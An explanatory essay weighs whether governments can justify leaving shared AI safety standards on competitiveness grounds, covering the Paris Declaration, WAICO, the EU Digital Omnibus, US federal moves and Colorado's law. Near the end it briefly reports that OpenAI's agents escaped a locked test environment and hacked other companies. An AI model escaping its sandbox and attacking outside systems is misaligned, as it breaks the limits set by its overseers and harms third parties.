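# Can a jurisdiction justify leaving a shared AI safety standard on grounds of competitiveness?

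## What is a shared AI safety standard, and what counts as leaving one?

A shared AI safety standard is a set of safety requirements for artificial intelligence that several jurisdictions have agreed to apply. A jurisdiction is any government that can make and enforce rules in a territory, whether a country, a US state, or the European Union. The requirements may concern how developers test a model before release, what they disclose about it, or whom they must tell when something goes wrong. The newest standards deal mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

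Governments have a reason to share standards because AI built in one country can hurt people in another. Economists call such a harm an externality: it falls on people outside the firm or jurisdiction that causes it, so those who cause it have too little reason to prevent it. If criminals use a model built in one country to shut down a hospital's computers in a second, the patients have no vote in the first country and no contract with the developer. (Externalities can also be benefits, as when one government publishes test results that help another to spot a dangerous model.)

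Safety requirements also take money and time to meet, and that burden falls only on the firms subject to them. Trade officials speak of a level playing field when competing firms bear comparable regulatory burdens. Firms do not have one if their government requires six weeks of testing and a neighbouring government requires none. The competitiveness argument is that a jurisdiction may leave a standard because the standard puts it at a disadvantage against rivals not subject to it. How much the jurisdiction has to justify depends first on what it agreed to, and existing agreements differ greatly in how binding they are.

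### Treaties, laws, declarations and tests

The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

A government that signs a treaty declares its support, but it joins and takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. According to LexBlog, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records a ratification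 by the EU on 15 May 2026. That was still the only one in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the treaty's slow progress. The Convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed the AI treaty without ratifying it. Even so, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not ratify. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention either, but it accepts much of it as customary law. According to Portfolio, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI treaty "expressive hard law" because governments improve their reputation by signing,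 while the text is broad enough that they need not make immediate, detailed changes at home.

The Convention's requirements are also weaker for companies than for governments. Article 3 (reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu) obliges each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, but it declares for itself how it will do so. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. Because private companies build nearly all frontier models, this is a large gap for a safety standard, even if the treaty may help protect human rights in public administration.

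Legislation shared by several countries can bind them more tightly than a treaty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national ratification, and authorities can fine firms that break it. A member state cannot leave the Act while remaining in the EU, but it can lobby to change the law or be slow to enforce it.

Political declarations are much weaker than both. A government signs one to announce what it intends to do, and if it doesn't follow through, it loses some credibility but breaks no law.

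Technical standards and evaluation methods are the least binding form of shared standard, and perhaps the easiest to agree on. They set out how to measure something, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack, and bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. Government institutes that test AI already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But governments can share a test without agreeing on what happens to a model that fails it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports, for example, that in November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for closer exchange on risk assessment while stressing that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

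### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Takaichi was commenting on a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened on 9 November 2026. About fifty people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). At the end of the meeting, governments and companies signed a joint declaration. Its text, available in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three commitments.

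The first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of human control over a model. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

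Under the second commitment, each actor takes responsibility according to its role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Policy makers recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This bears directly on the externality, because a developer that must pay for damage abroad has a reason to prevent it.

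The third commitment is to share information and give early warning, especially about serious cyber incidents and cases where developers lose control of a system. Policy makers also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards, but these are the standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. Models do not have to meet a common threshold, so a government with lax rules could honour this clause by enforcing them. Outside evaluation applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reporting the signatories will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. The firmest promises are the shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels and published findings, since an outsider could at least ask whether they exist. Even these have no deadline and no penalty for non-compliance.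 Libnanews noted that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

The Dutch government's text lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian prime minister's office named only six of these governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but named ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also counted four civil-society bodies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report. The Declaration remains open to new signatories, and the Canadian office expected to keep updating its list, so any count needs a date.

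The United States and China are on neither list. ABC Color reports that the US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but his government did not sign. The Canadian technology site BetaKit pointed out that Google and Meta did not sign either, and added that the commitments may achieve little without the two countries that lead in AI. That seems right about governments, but American companies are more divided, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have accepted commitments that their government has not.

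### WAICO and Pax Silica

Both absent powers lead their own groupings. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative. Eight more joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37, most of them in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). None of the nine governments on the Dutch list is among the 37.

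WAICO's stated purposes include tackling AI risks together and promoting safe and trustworthy AI, but the agreement's working provisions are mostly about building up members' capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement (Magliveras, 2026) includes no specific safety requirement for models, though he thinks WAICO could later produce binding principles without a new treaty. WAICO has not yet set a safety standard, so a member that ignored every known AI risk would not breach any specific obligation.

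Pax Silica, led by the United States, is about supply chains. In November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed its San Francisco Declaration. According to Anews, they want to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers. "Security" here means secure access to things like energy and logistics, and Anews reports no requirements for testing or releasing models.

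Of these three groupings, only the Paris signatories have agreed on anything resembling safety requirements for frontier models, and those are voluntary. The groupings are also not fully exclusive. Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both the Paris group and Pax Silica, and Georgia has signed the Council of Europe's Convention and joined WAICO.

### Five forms of departure

A government can depart from a standard by refusing to join it, leaving it, postponing it, weakening it or not enforcing it. People often say a government has "left" when it has done one of the other four.

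In February 2025, dozens of countries signed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence at an earlier summit in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. That statement is separate from the Declaration of November 2026 and has different signatories. China backed the 2025 statement, as DW (2025) reported, but is absent from the 2026 Declaration, which the United Kingdom signed. The reasons for refusing can differ too. Britain objected in 2025 that the text was weak, which has nothing to do with competitiveness. NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* quotes a British spokesperson who complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

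A government that never joined a standard has broken no commitment, because international agreements bind only those who consent to them. The Paris signatories therefore cannot accuse Washington or Beijing of a breach, but they may suffer the same harm as they would from one. Suppose a developer in a signatory country delays a model by two months for outside evaluation, while a competitor abroad releases immediately. The competitor gains two months whether its government withdrew from the standard last year or never signed it, and if its model is dangerous, the harm crosses borders just as easily in either case.

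Leaving a standard still differs from refusing to join it in two ways. Governments that wait to see who signs can take a refusal into account before they commit themselves, whereas a withdrawal upsets plans that others made relying on the promise. Members can also hold a fellow member to its commitment, while they can only persuade an outsider, offer it something, or attach conditions to trade. Neither difference is a good guide to the size of the damage. For the other governments, a refusal by the country where most of the leading developers work could easily matter more than the withdrawal of a small state with no frontier developer.

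Leaving, in the strict sense, means ending a commitment by the procedure in the agreement. For example, the United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, a year after giving notice. WAICO's agreement similarly requires at least one year's written notice, and Magliveras notes that a departing member must still meet obligations it has already incurred, such as unpaid contributions. The Council of Europe's Convention also has an exit clause. A government needs no such procedure to leave a political declaration, since it can simply stop doing what it announced.

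A jurisdiction can postpone a requirement without dropping it, as the EU did in 2026 with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. During the delay, the public goes without whatever protection the rule would have given. It is also hard to tell at the time whether a delay counts as leaving the standard, because a government that needs another year to prepare makes the same announcement as one that hopes the rule will never take effect.

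Weakening a standard means lowering its requirements while leaving it in place. The Council of Europe's Convention allows this. Article 3 requires each party to declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead, and a party may amend its choice at any time. A party that switched from the first option to the second could relieve its AI developers of specific duties and remain a member in good standing.

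The fifth form, not enforcing, is the hardest to see from outside because the law does not change. EU countries share rules on vehicle emissions, and in December 2016 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for not applying the penalties in their own laws to Volkswagen, which had installed software that cheated on emissions tests.

Cases like this require a distinction between formal and substantive adherence. A jurisdiction adheres formally when it has the laws, institutions and documents that a standard requires. It adheres substantively when it applies and enforces them, so that the conduct they govern changes. For example, a government could adhere formally to the Paris Declaration's provision on whistleblower channels by setting up a confidential address, announcing it and appointing an official to run it. Its adherence would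 be substantive if employees of AI companies reported dangers through the channel, kept their jobs, and saw an authority act on their reports. A reader could confirm formal adherence from the government's official documents but would learn very little from them about substantive adherence.

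## Which governments have cited competitiveness against AI safety rules?

Since 2025 the European Union, the US federal government and the state of Colorado have each delayed, weakened or dropped AI rules, citing competitiveness or a similar reason. None of them left a shared standard it had joined. The EU's members changed their shared law together, the United States refused to sign declarations, and most of the other decisions concerned domestic rules.

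Governments rarely make the full competitiveness argument, which names a rival that is not bound by the rule. More often a minister says that a rule will hurt innovation or growth, which could be true even if every country had the same rule. The two claims need different evidence. Some proposed rules also fail for unrelated reasons. Canada's federal AI bill, for example, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

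### The European Union

Many of the AI Act's most demanding requirements apply to providers of systems classified as high-risk. The requirements cover data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. High-risk systems include standalone ones, such as biometric systems, and safety components in products like machinery.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed these duties before they took effect. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was due to enter into force three days later.

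The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds that the EU was not ready. The technical standards setting out how providers can meet the AI Act's general duties were late, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. The legislators concluded that starting in August 2026 risked a significant increase in costs. The preamble cites competitiveness in support of a different measure, coordinated technical standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product-safety laws.

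The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), opens by referring to a programme to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens. It then says that missing standards and authorities could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had made the full competitiveness argument in a 2024 report. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, he warned that the EU was losing the innovation race to the United States and China, and suggested pausing the AI Act until the threats from AI were clearer.

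The unreadiness seems to have been real. In October 2026 Andres Ojaver, a data privacy consultant who lectures at Tallinn University of Technology, gave the same explanation for the delay and added that member states were still establishing their market surveillance authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). But the EU was partly to blame, because national governments had to set up these authorities, and the same governments sit in the Council, which approved the postponement.

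A lack of readiness also explains only part of the Omnibus. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only those deadlines. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties now won't start before then even if the standards are ready early.

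Other changes lighten the rules permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support this understanding. Mid-sized companies get some of the concessions that small ones already had. The delay will also have a lasting effect. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a later start exempts more of them.

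The Commission prepared no impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. It initially estimated savings of 297 to 433 million euros, less than one euro per EU resident. An impact assessment would normally compare such savings with the protection that people lose in the meantime. More than 120 civil society groups objected to the Commission's wider digital package, which also covered data protection. EU officials denied that any foreign government had influenced the package.

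The Omnibus hardly weakened the EU's rules on frontier safety. It left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and its postponement covers only the high-risk chapter. Developers of the most powerful models must still test them for safety and report incidents. Legislators removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice for general-purpose models through a formal legal act, but developers can still rely on a code that has passed the official assessment. They also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

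All 27 member states remain subject to the same rules and new dates. No member gained an advantage over another, so the Omnibus is poor evidence of what happens when one government leaves a standard while its partners stay.

### The US federal government

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a successor can cancel it without asking Congress. Biden's order was a light-touch measure that required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. It was a domestic rule, so revoking it broke no promise to another country.

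Three weeks later the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Rediff's *US, UK refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. He also wanted international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*.

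Both remarks are about growth, and neither depends on what rivals do. China, the obvious rival, had signed the statement. The statement was non-binding, so it would not have restrained China or the United States much. Vance also criticised the EU's data protection and online platform laws, and warned against working with authoritarian governments.

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and sought to limit federal funding for states whose laws diverged from his administration's approach. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the administration argued that state laws were paralysing, inconsistent and a hindrance to innovation. A single strict federal law would remove the inconsistency just as well as a lax one, but the order set no deadline for a federal framework. The order also raised an objection unrelated to competition. According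 to Mondaq, it named Colorado's act as an example of laws "requiring entities to embed ideological bias within models".

The clearest case of citing a rival came in a private phone call in May 2026. Trump was about to sign an order that would have given the government up to 90 days of access to the most powerful models before their public release. The order was partly a response to concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had developed but declined to release publicly over safety fears. Trump dropped the order on the day he was due to sign it.

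Politico and other media reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards.

This is weak evidence of the government's own reasoning, since it consists of press reports about a call from someone who had left his post. The order also seems unlikely to have held American firms back much, because its drafters had said it created no licensing or approval requirement, though Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary review could later become mandatory. Tech companies had reportedly pushed to cut the 90 days to 14.

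Within weeks, Trump signed a smaller version of the order. The June order asked developers to give the government access to frontier models before wider release. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, calls it a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review window and reports that it followed months of infighting. By early July the government was negotiating voluntary standards with the companies, including benchmarks and timelines for new models. The government still ended up with a review, so if the warning about China had an effect, it was to weaken that review.

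In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to the US administration, asked the G20 group of major economies to support what he called the Carolina Principles. Governments that sign up agree not to write entirely new regulatory systems for AI, and to add rules only where existing law cannot deal with something novel. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* presents this as an attempt to protect competitiveness, but it quotes Kratsios giving a different reason, that governments should not treat each new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

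A government that worries about an uneven playing field can press laxer countries to tighten their rules or stricter ones to loosen theirs. The United States chose the second approach. Reuters reported that China had signed up, though Beijing had not confirmed it. Industry support was not unanimous. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the same G20 governments to establish safety testing. Later that month, in the opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. If Gold is right, an argument that relies on Chinese indifference to AI risk is weaker than it seems.

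The United States does sign some AI declarations, including a 2026 statement for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI that China and dozens of other countries also signed after a summit in New Delhi. The statement contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*.

In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on military AI, which 35 of the more than 80 participating countries endorsed. Officials at the event said a country that limits itself could fall behind rivals who face fewer constraints, which is the competitiveness argument applied to security rather than profit. Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which draws on Reuters, does not identify these officials as American or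 Chinese, so the remark is better evidence of the general mood than of why either country refused.

### Colorado

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated decisions. They also had to assess the impact of their systems and run risk management programmes. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with public reservations and immediately asked legislators to revise it.

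Several attempts to amend Colorado's 2024 AI act failed, and a special legislative session then postponed its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement law is clearly weaker. It drops the compulsory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, which *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) counts among the old act's most burdensome requirements. The new law focuses instead on telling people when software helps to make important decisions about them, and it still covers a wide range of such decisions, including those on jobs, housing and health care.

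The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) quotes Polis as saying that replacing the old law "will boost Colorado innovation". ColoradoBiz's *Colorado signs AI and regulatory reform bills to boost business climate* (2026) reports that supporters also hoped for a better business climate. Underlying these hopes was a more specific fear that the old law would drive companies out of the state, which is the competitiveness argument proper, with the other 49 states as rivals. Compliance costs for small businesses and school districts were a separate complaint, and would have mattered even if no company could move.

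Federal pressure probably also helps explain why Colorado's legislature finally passed a new law. The Justice Department challenged a diversity provision in the old act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. By May, the old act was unlikely to be enforced on schedule. But Polis had been asking for changes for two years, since well before the court order and Trump's order of December 2025. Competitiveness probably helps explain why he wanted a new law.

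Colorado's AI act resembled the EU's in structure, but the state had not agreed with anyone to apply it.

### The United Kingdom's two decisions

The United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 but signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026. In 2025 Downing Street said that it would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". According to BusinessCloud, the government found the text impractical and its treatment of national security inadequate, and said that it did not reflect British positions on "opportunity and security".

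None of these statements cites competitiveness directly, and the closest term, "opportunity", is only loosely related to it. The government's wider policy is more suggestive, since Mondaq describes it as deliberately lighter than the EU's in order to compete on AI adoption. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, who warned that by refusing to sign, Britain risked undercutting the credibility it had earned on AI safety.

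By November 2026, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July. The new Declaration also dealt with the kind of security questions that Britain had found missing in 2025, so signing it is consistent with Britain's stated reason for refusing the first text.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he called for an urgent international agreement on human control of AI. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. The attack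 helps to explain his tone, but it cannot explain the signature because it came after the Paris meeting.

Signing probably placed little burden on British firms, since the Declaration leaves safety standards to national authorities and Britain had no general AI law. Its science minister, Patrick Vallance, had told parliament in March 2026 that "there is no bill at the moment". Britain could therefore join without giving up its lighter approach, and its change of mind doesn't prove that it would accept a standard that put its developers at a real disadvantage.

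### The cases compared

In the last column of the table, "yes" means that several governments had agreed on the standard, even if the government making the decision had not joined it.

| Decision | What the government did | Reason it gave | What else explains it | Shared standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Postponed high-risk duties and weakened some others | Late standards and authorities; competitiveness as a wider aim | Draghi report, pressure from business | Yes, but all members changed it together |
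| US, 2023 executive order, January 2025 | Revoked it | Growth (Vance, three weeks later) | Change of president | No |
| US, Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused to join | Excessive regulation could kill the industry | Dislike of EU digital laws, distrust of China | Yes, non-binding |
| US, order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Moved to challenge other jurisdictions' rules | Inconsistent laws hinder innovation | Objection to "ideological bias" | No |
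| US, military AI declaration, February 2026 | Refused to join | No American reason reported; unnamed officials feared falling behind rivals | Strained relations with allies | Yes, non-binding |
| US, model review, May and June 2026 | Dropped a draft order, then signed a weaker one | Reported warning from Sacks about China | Industry lobbying, infighting | No |
| US, G20 request, September 2026 | Asked others not to write AI-specific systems of rules | Existing law is usually enough | Interests of American AI companies | No, a proposal for lighter rules |
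| Colorado, 2024 act, replaced May 2026 | Postponed it, then replaced it with a weaker law | Innovation | Lawsuit, federal pressure, compliance costs | No |
| UK, Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused to join | Text impractical and weak on security | Lighter approach to regulation than the EU's | Yes, non-binding |
| UK, Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Joined | International cooperation on AI risks | New prime minister, stronger text on security, low cost | Yes, non-binding |

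## What does the competitiveness argument claim?

Written out in full, the competitiveness argument has six premises:

1. The standard imposes a real cost on those who follow it.
2. Rivals do not bear that cost, or bear much less of it.
3. The difference shifts business or technical capability to the rivals.
4. The shift does serious harm.
5. Departing from the standard would prevent that harm.
6. No milder measure would prevent it.

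If all six hold, the argument concludes, the jurisdiction may depart from the standard.

### Testing the premises

The burden on developers is the easiest part of the argument to check, because developers keep records of what they spend on testing and when they release models. It should be measured against what a developer would have done anyway, so a law that requires six weeks of testing adds no burden for a developer that already tests its models for that long.

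To find out whether rivals avoid the burden, an official has to read their laws and check how strictly their authorities enforce them. Rules on subjects other than safety count too, because a Chinese developer that waits three months for a content review is delayed as much as an American one that waits three months for a safety test.

It is much harder to prove that the cost shifts business or capability to rivals, since companies move or fall behind for many reasons. Good evidence would be that developers subject to a rule left or fell behind while similar developers outside it did not. Surveys are weaker evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites one by Tech Nation, a British organisation for start-ups, in which 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But considering a move does not commit a founder to making it, and Tech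 Nation referred specifically to constraints on talent and on capital for growing companies, which changing a safety rule would not fix.

When an AI company moves operations abroad, the harm to the country losing them depends on which operations move. Losing a sales office does little harm, but a country that loses its only frontier developer may also lose the staff who could have advised its government on AI.

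Leaving a shared standard helps a jurisdiction's competitiveness only if the standard was hurting it. If a developer is moving away for cheaper electricity, repealing a testing requirement won't keep it there. Rival jurisdictions may also loosen their own rules in response, and the jurisdiction would then lose the standard's protection without gaining an advantage.

A government can usually try milder measures than leaving the standard. It could shorten the tests, pay for them, exempt small firms or give everyone another year to prepare. Until it has considered these, it can't claim that leaving is necessary.

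Even if all six premises are true, the argument is incomplete, because leaving the standard also gives up the protection it provides. Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, challenges the common view that the United States should not regulate AI unless China does too. He thinks the view contains an important point, but compares it with refusing to pass the Clean Air Act until China passed one. Nobody would have argued for that, because the Act reduces harm to Americans whatever China does. Likewise, if a safety test prevents attacks on American hospitals, Americans benefit even if Chinese developers never run it. Leaving is therefore justified only if the harm from falling behind is larger than the harm the standard prevents, and how to weigh the two is partly a moral question.

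### Three kinds of harm

People who make the argument have different harms in mind, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

The economic version of the argument claims that a jurisdiction will lose investment and jobs if it keeps the shared standard. This was the fear in Colorado, and it can be checked against employment and investment figures. The loss is partly a transfer, since a job that leaves Denver may move to Austin. A government can also often offset the loss with subsidies or tax relief, without changing the safety rule.

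In the strategic version, the jurisdiction loses military or political power. The argument works only against a rival that might use its advantage to attack or coerce, so Americans make it about China, not France. Money is a poor remedy for this loss, but the loss is also difficult to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. He then asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, how long it lasts, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

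In the safety version of the argument, careful actors lose influence because careless ones overtake them. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar effect among companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that when recruits tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those firms become more interested in the practice. He believes this works best for the leading company.

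The safety version of the argument depends on what the leader does with its lead. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. It can spend four months on tests and safeguards and still release its model two months before its rival. If it releases the model immediately, the public gets a model without those safeguards six months sooner than the careless developer could have supplied one. In that case the lead has not improved safety, and it may have reduced it if the rival cuts its own testing to catch up.

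A government that drops a safety standard to protect such a lead gives up safeguards now so that it can insist on them later. Abiri describes this attitude as "win first, tidy up later". The government needs to name a date or a level of capability at which it will stop to add safeguards. Otherwise, its only remaining reason for staying ahead is strategic.

Leading AI companies do sometimes give up some of their lead for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is the company's own account. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum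 grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These cases show that a leader can slow down, but OpenAI did so only after an accident, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Sacks, OpenAI and the Trump administration

David Sacks names China as the rival. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed it could compete with American developers, he praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order. Abiri quotes him as writing that the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Moriarty (2026) reports in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that in June 2026 Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months.

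If he is right about the size of the lead, it is reasonable to worry about delay. A rule that held back every American model by three months would cut the lead by a third to a half. The lead would then stay at three to six months, as long as developers could work on the next model while testers examined the last one. A rule that slowed the research itself would be more serious, because China could then gain a little every month.

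Sacks does not object to caution as such. When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September 2026, he told them to "go ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. He pointed out that their companies set the frontier and could slow down without a law. He also thought slowing down would be good business, since customers prefer predictable models. In his view, demanding regulation first would suggest that they were attempting regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. He added that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement.

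This advice is hard to reconcile with his warnings about China, which would gain as much from a voluntary three-month delay as from a compulsory one. Perhaps the best defence is that a company can end a voluntary slowdown immediately if a rival catches up, while Congress might need years to repeal a law.

OpenAI has warned of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the least burdensome rules. Abiri quotes two of OpenAI's 2025 submissions to governments. In March, OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. In its April response to a British government consultation on copyright, it said that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance.

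The claim is plausible, because a developer can train a model wherever it finds enough chips and electricity, then sell it over the internet. OpenAI also knows better than any outsider how it chooses its sites, although it benefits if governments believe that it might go elsewhere. The threat to leave is much stronger against rules on how developers train models than against rules on what they sell, because a developer that moves from California to Dubai still has to meet California's requirements for products sold in California.

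The Trump administration cites all three harms. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and reap economic and military benefits. Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if they paused AI development to work on safety. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has likewise said that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

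Abiri traces the theory behind this argument to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a large imbalance of power keeps the peace because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied similar reasoning to AI and argued that early leadership brings advantages that compound. If so, a government could reasonably accept some accidents to avoid falling permanently behind a hostile power.

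Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, openly accepts that trade-off. When he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.) His position is consistent as a strategic argument, but a government that holds it cannot also claim to need the lead for safety, since it has already said it will use the lead to move faster.

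The American case is weakest on causation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that excessive American regulation is the reason. The federal government had imposed very few rules on AI developers, so there was little to repeal. Sacks could answer that stricter rules would have closed the gap sooner. That would be a reason to be careful about new rules, but not a reason to think that dropping existing ones would restore the lead.

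### Abiri's case against deregulation

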